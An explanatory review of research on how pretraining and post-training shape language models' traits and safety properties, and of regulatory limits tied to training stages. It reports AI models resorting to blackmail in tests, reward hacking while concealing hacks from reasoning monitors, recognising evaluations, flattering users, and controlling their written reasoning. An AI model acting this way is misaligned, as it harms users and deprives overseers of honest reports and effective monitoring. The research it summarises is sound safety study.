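Like toxicity in the 4chan experiment, a character trait can correspond to a direction in the space of a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. To find such a direction, researchers have the model produce two sets of text that differ in the trait, then subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other:

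$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that activations contain only two numbers, which average (5, 2) when the model writes cruel text and (1, 2) when it writes kind text. The direction for cruelty is then (4, 0), because only the first number differs. Researchers can steer the model by adding this direction to its activations while it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

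Here $\|v\|$ is the length of $v$, $\mu$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. With $\mu = 6$ and $c = 0.5$, the activations move 3 units, so (1, 2) becomes (4, 2), three quarters of the way to the cruel average. If the text then becomes crueller, the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

### Character traits early in pretraining

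In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for the traits evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous in 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. Alex wants to cause suffering in one description and has a strong ethical compass in its counterpart. Both descriptions are followed by a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers used only those that scored above 50 on both.

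The method first worked after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier checkpoints could not write well enough for the test, so the directions may have formed sooner. After 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. When steered towards evil, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Sycophancy and impoliteness were also easy to steer by then. Humour was much harder, and its direction had little effect even at the end of pretraining.

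As controls, the researchers tried random directions of the same length and directions computed after shuffling the labels on the two sets of text. Both had little effect, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. Steering the finished base model still had a moderate effect on average. It raised the model's evil score from 1.5 to about 13 on descriptions of Alex and from 1.3 to about 23 in dialogues, with wide variation between responses.

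The early directions were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Even in the finished base model, evil directions from descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another, though each could steer the other kinds of text. It is therefore misleading to describe the model as storing a single evil direction that later stages inherit.

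Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added directions from pretraining checkpoints to the post-trained models. Directions from the first 100 billion tokens could still steer Olmo 3 Instruct. SFT weakened only the impolite direction's effect. DPO removed much of the effect of the evil and sycophantic directions, and reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

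That conclusion goes beyond the measurements, which show how much a model's behavior changes when someone steers it. DPO made Olmo 3 harder to steer towards evil, but this doesn't show how often the model behaved badly without steering. The evil direction also seemed to work better after SFT than before. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that directions are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but this can't explain the increase when the direction comes from the base model. In Apertus 8B, their second model, the four traits also had directions at the earliest available checkpoint. However, evil directions extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

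Post-training changes some directions in a model's internal representations more than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and Cai (2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models and could be used to steer both. The refusal direction differed between them, and the base model's version had limited effect on the post-trained model.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took the direction for the default assistant character from two post-trained models and added it to their base models. The base models then described themselves more like helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI apparently came during post-training. This partly supports the persona selection model, since the assistant seems to build on characters the base model had already learned, but post-training also added to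 them.

### Moral categories

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models distinguish between kinds of moral concern. They used moral foundations theory, which divides these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, they averaged a model's activations on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios in which someone broke only a social convention. They did this for seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and for the post-trained version of each.

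They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category. Each post received a score for how far its activations lay along a direction, and the researchers compared these scores with those of a social-norm baseline:

$$\tilde W_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is how far scores in one group would have to move on average to match the other group's distribution. Dividing by $\sigma$, the typical spread within the groups, allows comparisons between models whose activations differ in size. If three posts about care score 10, 12 and 14 and three baseline texts score 9, 11 and 13, each baseline score has to move by 1. The spread is 2, so the separability is 0.5.

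All seven base models separated all five categories from the baseline, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post from the category outscores a baseline text about 69% of the time at 0.71 and about 55% of the time at 0.16, compared with 50% by chance. The values look somewhat stronger because they come from whichever layer separated the groups best. The base models therefore represent these distinctions, but some of them only weakly.

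Post-training changed the separation differently across models. It rose by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five categories in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B changed by at most 0.14 in any category. Yu and colleagues measured these changes at the layer where the base model had done best, so some of the declines could mean that the separation had moved to another layer.

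Steering with these directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, and in 68 of 70 cases the change was nearly proportional to the steering strength. After post-training, steering at the same relative strength changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers about 3.5 times as much as before and Mistral's about 20 times as much, but it changed the Qwen models' answers only a quarter to a half as much. A base model can therefore contain a moral distinction while post-training largely determines how much that distinction affects its answers.

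### Components that carry a user's opinion

Researchers studying sycophancy have compared individual components as well as directions. A transformer's attention step consists of many attention heads, each of which moves selected information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry a user's opinion, using science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. On one question, it switched from helium to hydrogen.

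To measure a head's contribution, they ran the prompt with the opinion but replaced that head's output with its output from the prompt without the opinion. They then calculated

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{replaced}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If replacing one head's output reduces the deficit to 1.4, the result is 0.6/6, or 0.1, so the replacement has undone a tenth of the opinion's effect.

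Some attention heads in the earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Answer-retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the answer the model is about to give. On questions where the model had always given in to the opinion, replacing the outputs of just four opinion heads made it give in 13.5% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model. The table shows how many of the ten strongest heads were the same in both models, and the average effect of the ten that were strongest after instruction tuning.

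| Type of head | Shared heads | Effect in base model | Effect after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Answer-retrieval | 9 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Most of this mechanism therefore existed before post-training. Post-training more than doubled the effect of the leading opinion heads and left answer retrieval unchanged. The doubling probably overstates the general change, because heads picked for their strength in one model tend to look weaker in another. A line fitted to all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase overall.

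The instruction-tuned model also received its prompts in a chat format, while the base model received plain text, so some of the increase could come from the chat format. Both versions received the opinion as a bare statement, such as "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to. The comparison covers only one base model. It also includes only questions on which both versions gave in, so it doesn't show that the tuned model gave in more often.

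When the user objected without naming an answer, as in "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was responsible. Checkpoint studies likewise found that models react differently to bare challenges than to stated opinions. Chen and colleagues did not look for this second set of heads in the base model.

### From presence to cause

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on harmful traits, because the representations form there. But a model can represent a trait without tending to show it, and it needs some representation of cruelty to follow the plot of a novel. The finished base model had represented evil since the first fraction of a percent of its training, yet it scored 1.5 out of 100 for the trait without steering.

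*Represented but misread* measures the gap between what a model's activations encode and what it answers, using a question with a known answer, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Given one newspaper text of each kind, a simple classifier using a typical model's activations would rate the AI text as more AI-like about 97% of the time. Qwen3 8B's own answers did so only about 40% of the time before post-training and 24% after it. Its activations contained the information, but its answers tended to rate the human text as more AI-like. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as those using activations, so decoding a property from a model may show little more than that the property was easy to detect in the text.

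A small amount of fine-tuning could change how the answers used this information. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary fine-tuning conversations improved OLMo 2's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages. It also made the model's judgements of chat messages worse than chance, because the signs of AI writing in news did not apply to chat. The representation of the texts changed little. Fine-tuning therefore caused the change in behaviour, although the representation came from pretraining.

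Almost any large corpus may also produce these directions. Olmo 3 and Apertus had different training mixtures and tokenisers, yet both developed directions for the same four traits. If every large model has an evil direction, its presence can't explain why one model behaves worse than another. Tests with shuffled labels show that a direction is specific to a trait, but linking it to particular pretraining text requires changing that text. The 4chan experiment made such a change, and its results suggest that a model with a clearer representation of a bad trait can behave better after later treatment.

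Post-training can also substantially shape a representation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's activations. A comparison of Olmo 3's checkpoints suggested that SFT was critical in forming this representation.

A base model may have learned from other models' post-training. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release contains chatbot transcripts, and some developers deliberately add instruction data to pretraining. The closest available control is *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post that tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, both trained after ChatGPT's release, the base and chat models seemed to use the same internal direction to refuse. LLaMA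 1 7B, trained on earlier text, also refused about half the requests, but its refusal mechanism matched its chat version's less well. Its refusals were often short claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

Chatbot transcripts could explain that difference, but LLaMA 1 was also a less capable model from an earlier generation. Its refusals show that a model can learn to decline requests without being trained on ChatGPT's answers. Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were also claims of incompetence.

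Models trained only on historical text would be a stronger control. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930 and the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. No published study appears to have looked for trait directions in their base versions. Directions for cruelty and flattery would be unsurprising, since old novels contain plenty of both. A direction that matched a modern assistant's way of refusing would be much stronger evidence that models can learn such directions without chatbot transcripts.

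## Evidence from production models and their training pipelines

Developers of commercial models have the data and checkpoints from each stage of training, which outsiders rarely see. With these, developers can test how a released model would have behaved if training had stopped early, or search its training data for the origin of a behavior. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published such investigations in 2026.

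### Gemini with only supervised fine-tuning

The finding that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together appears in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from June 2026. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied SFT with Gemini's own data, but left out the later stages, including reinforcement learning. It compared the results with the released models on several kinds of test:

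- In alignment dilemmas, an automated grader judged whether the model made the wrong decision and whether it realised it was in a test.
- Refusal tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that merely looked harmful.
- In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and the grader checked whether it cheated. A script that the model was not allowed to edit timed the result.
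- The models also answered 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, and graders looked for various unwanted behaviours. Many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

To the team's surprise, the SFT-only models scored very similarly to the released ones, so later training, including reinforcement learning, explains little of the released models' behavior on these tests. *Value Drifts* similarly found that SFT set most of a model's stances and that later training on standard preference data changed them little.

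The comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, because every model in it had been through both. Separating them would require a crossed experiment. Similar averages could also hide differences, since two models can misbehave equally often but on different prompts, as Huang and Cai found with sycophancy.

The team limits its claim to Gemini and says future versions may differ. One reader suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning might be weak. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measures only the effect of the later training Google used, not the most that such training could achieve.

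### Traits inherited from a teacher model

When SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that show it often works poorly as a remedy. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates why, using three traits of SFT-only Gemini. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, denied that the year was 2026, or expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

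The team suspected that the blackmail and the confusion about dates came from the teacher, the earlier model that writes the responses a new model trains on. To test this, it trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Both behaviors persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the team used Olmo 3's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Since the prompts and the base model were the same, the responses caused the difference.

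Distress fell when the prompts changed, but the choice of teacher hardly affected it. After both were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini's base model showed more distress than Olmo's, so the base model seems to have contributed.

The team then changed the teacher for only some of the prompts. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts where either teacher's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, it chose 540 where either response involved roleplay. Both sets gave the same pattern:

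| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From Olmo's teachers | Present |
| From Olmo's teachers | From Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts dropped | From Gemini | Still present |

Changing the teacher for 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the behaviour, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Persona selection may explain the difference, because deleting bad examples removes evidence for a trait but adds none against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gemini's other responses make the odds 9 to 1 that the assistant is a character who doubts the date. Dropping the date prompts leaves those odds unchanged. If each response that accepts the date halves the odds, ten of them reduce the odds to less than 1 to 100.

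Google DeepMind considers this explanation plausible but unproven, because mild traces of a trait in the remaining responses could have the same effect. The differences between the three traits are also evidence against a single "Gemini" character that accounts for all of them. Subliminal learning is a less likely cause, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

A lack of ability probably doesn't explain the drop in blackmail either. Olmo itself hardly ever noticed the opportunity, but Gemini trained on Olmo's data noticed it only slightly less often than Gemini trained on other responses. Gemini trained on Olmo's data was also the least likely to use the opportunity after noticing it.

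These results complicate the first Gemini experiment, because the outputs of one post-trained model become training data for the next. A model whose only post-training was SFT may still carry the effects of its teacher's reinforcement learning.

### Habits that began with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

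The cause was a reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other responses to the same task. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

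GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's training stages might have blamed SFT for a habit that an earlier model had learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-5.5 without those examples, so the evidence that they passed on the habit is weaker than the evidence about the reward.

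Reinforcement learning can also change whether a model admits to misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which the training signal put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks, though the run was not part of training any production model.

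### Two explanations for blackmail

Unlike Google, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic attribute blackmail by Claude 4 largely to gaps in safety training, which the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour this over two other explanations they considered, that training in good conduct had accidentally encouraged blackmail or that training in other skills had generalised badly. Anthropic put the point more strongly in a public post, naming internet text about evil AI as the original source and saying that post-training "wasn't making it worse", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

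A smaller Claude model's behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, even without prior training on special documents. That run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. The result is evidence against the idea that safety training encouraged blackmail, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on programming or other skills would have done.

Another experiment, by Kutasov and colleagues, supports the idea of gaps more directly. They added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats used for harmlessness training, although the tools didn't help with the requests. Misbehaviour in the agent tests then fell faster during reinforcement learning.

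Google's and Anthropic's explanations are compatible. Google kept the base model fixed and changed the SFT responses, while Anthropic kept the chat data fixed and added stories about well-behaved AI before that data in training. Each change made a difference, as one would expect if blackmail depends on both. Neither company varied both in the same experiment, so their results don't show which matters more. The effect of earlier documents may also vary between developers, since OpenAI's midtraining test showed no consistent benefit in agent tasks.

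### Tracing lost refusals to preference pairs

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to trace behaviour to individual training examples. It used open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) so it could change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official model.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* began with a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but often complied with such requests if they included an instruction like "no more than 50 words".

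To find the cause, the researchers compared the direction of this change with the direction in which each preference pair would push the model:

$$\text{score}_i = \cos\big(\bar h(y_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar h(y_{\text{SFT}}),\;\; \bar h(y_i^{+}) - \bar h(y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the SFT model's average activation over a response. The first difference compares $\bar h$ for the DPO and SFT models' responses to the same harmful prompt, averaged over 150 prompts. The second compares $\bar h$ for the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$. A high score means that the preferred response differs from the rejected one in a similar way to how the DPO model's responses differ from the SFT model's. In one high-scoring pair, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected response was a refusal.

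The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs, changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt performance on the tests of maths, instruction-following or excessive refusal. It also reduced harmful responses more than using rankings from a language model or from training gradients did. It cost about \$30, compared with \$500 for the language-model rankings and \$320 for the gradient rankings. Because the retraining changed only the preference data, the results show that these pairs contributed to the fault, but not the effect of any single pair, since the 30,000 pairs removed were 8%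 of the dataset. The last row is another sign that a model's habits can come from the models that write its training data.

### Predicting the effects before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, tried to predict such changes before DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They grouped related features, grouped preference pairs by topic, and calculated

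$$\text{shift} = \bar u_m(\text{pairs on one topic}) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs}),$$

where $\bar u_m$ measures how much more the features in group $m$ appear in preferred responses than in rejected ones, averaged over the pairs. Suppose that, among pairs about crime in fiction, a refusal feature appears only in the preferred response 10% of the time and only in the rejected response 50% of the time. Its average is −0.4. If the average elsewhere is zero, the shift is also −0.4, which predicts fewer refusals on this topic.

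The method was tested on Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in how features changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$), and 58% for changes specific to certain prompts. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for other kinds of prompts could be less accurate.

The method correctly predicted that DPO would weaken refusals, partly because some pairs preferred compliance when a harmful request was presented as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent this by adjusting the reward:

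$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y),$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability.

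Narrower habits were harder to fix. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, DPO taught a model to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, invent links to sensitive resources, and write enthusiastic stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best corrections reduced these kinds of behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Even after the questionable fan fiction was removed from the DPO data, DPO still made the model more willing to write it. Bhalla and colleagues found many more such examples in the SFT data and suspect that other DPO pairs strengthened what SFT had already taught.

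Refusals may be unusually easy to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, left-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. Except for refusal, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Removing 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings".

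The ranking methods could work. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, a language model identified nearly all the bad examples, and removing them eliminated the misalignment they caused. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that most of the other behaviours belonged to an assistant character that Olmo 3 had already learned in midtraining, which included chat data. Training on coding problems alone also brought out left-leaning answers, but not refusals.

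They also started from the checkpoint before midtraining and trained it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for the remarks about feelings. These were small training runs, and only about half of the main fine-tuned model's responses counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. Still, the results suggest that whether a developer can remove a behaviour by filtering SFT data depends partly on what the model learned before SFT.

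## Laws and proposed limits that depend on the division into stages

Regulators and companies also use the division into stages to decide who is responsible for a model or when to stop developing it. European rules compare the size of a later training run with the size of the original run, and OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable a model may become during pretraining. Both use the training in one stage as a guide to what the final model will be like.

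### The European threshold for modifying a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties such as documenting the model, summarising its training content and having a copyright policy. According to European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

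The Commission considers a model to begin with its "large pre-training run" and counts anything the original provider does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, as work on the same model. Someone else who carries out the same fine-tuning can become a new provider.

Olmo 3 shows how high the threshold is. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The threshold is a third of that, $3.6 \times 10^{23}$, which is enough to fine-tune the model on 1.9 trillion tokens. LIMA's thousand examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so a company would have to train on them 2.5 million times to count as a provider.

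If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other model. For a 32-billion-parameter model without systemic risk, that limit allows training on about 170 billion tokens.

Much smaller amounts of training can change behaviour greatly. The last 0.2% of training made Tice and colleagues' base models far better or far worse aligned, depending on the documents used. But O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data substantially resisted fine-tuning equal to about 0.05% of their original training, while models with only post-training safeguards lost their resistance after much less. The effect of a given amount of fine-tuning depends on the base model, so no fixed share of computation can predict it well.

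The Commission's threshold is defensible, because one low enough to catch every harmful modification would also turn thousands of firms that tune a model on their own paperwork into providers. The Commission expected few modifications to reach one third at the time, and a company whose modification does reach it has duties only for that modification. Lowering the threshold would also achieve less than it might seem, because most of these duties concern documentation and copyright, and only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them for dangerous behaviour.

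California's SB 53 relies less on the division. Its threshold for a frontier model is $10^{26}$ operations, and a developer must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it makes. Even a threshold on the combined total can miss advanced models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

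*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more capable models will come from larger-scale pretraining, while companies have been turning to other methods. One response is to measure the results of pretraining instead of the resources it uses.

### OpenAI's case for limiting pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made that proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measure is the base model's average loss per token on text it has not trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it measures how well a model predicts text, not how often it succeeds at tasks, though the two have been surprisingly well correlated.

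OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of code from its own software. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical chance of the model giving the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

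Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that other techniques mostly make use of abilities prediction has already produced. Further transformative abilities should therefore appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although Pachocki does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, so at the recent pace OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027.

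Under the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

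Loss has advantages over benchmarks and computation as a basis for limits. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, and it covers only abilities that someone thought to test. Loss keeps falling as models improve, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency that a limit on computation would miss.

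*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged in the measure: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular danger, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Companies are hard to compare partly because their tokenisers differ. Suppose two models give the same word a probability of 16.5%, which is a total loss of 1.8. The average loss per token is 1.8 if the tokeniser keeps the word whole but 0.9 if it splits the word in two, though both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by bytes of text instead of tokens would remove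 this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

Loss rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. In an invented example with two possible tokens, model A always gives the right token a probability of 60%, for a loss of 0.51. Model B gives it 99% on nine questions out of ten and 30% on the tenth, for an average loss of 0.13. B's loss is much lower, but its first choice is wrong on a tenth of the questions, while A's is always right.

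### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report these figures:

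| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 (measured on different data from OpenAI's), but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability, but not its maximum.

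The OpenAI figures resemble a crossed experiment with one model missing, which is GPT-4.5's base with o3's reinforcement learning. If o3 and GPT-4o had equivalent base models, o3's extra reinforcement learning accounts for the 22-point difference between them. GPT-4.5's better pretraining added 10 points without that training. If the two gains add up, GPT-4.5's base would have scored 159 after o3's training, but an interaction could make the true figure higher or lower. Nearly equal losses also don't prove that the base models were equivalent, because midtraining on mathematics could prepare a model for reinforcement learning without much changing how well it predicts OpenAI's code.

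These figures rule out a formula that converts loss directly into capability. They are weaker evidence about whether pretraining still matters, partly because they come from a period when it changed little. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and attributes nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training. Since then, loss has fallen quickly and mathematical ability has improved sharply, as one would expect from Pachocki's account. However, according to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis, growth in the capability index has not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss.

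Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make the loss look worse with little commercial harm, since customers don't pay for a good loss. For example, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Experiments on learning rates suggest that this might even help, because models pretrained at a constant rate scored worse as base models but better after SFT. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a capable model never uses the letter Z, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a new tokeniser or training objective was an honest improvement or an evasion.

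The third drawback concerns safety. If only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of the task. Kaplan also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same post-training process. Lower scores are better:

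| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan suggests that a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training. Such an interaction would favour more pretraining, but four models are too few to establish it, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

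OpenAI has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning reveals less. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan still considers this the smaller risk because the monitoring models can improve along with pretraining.

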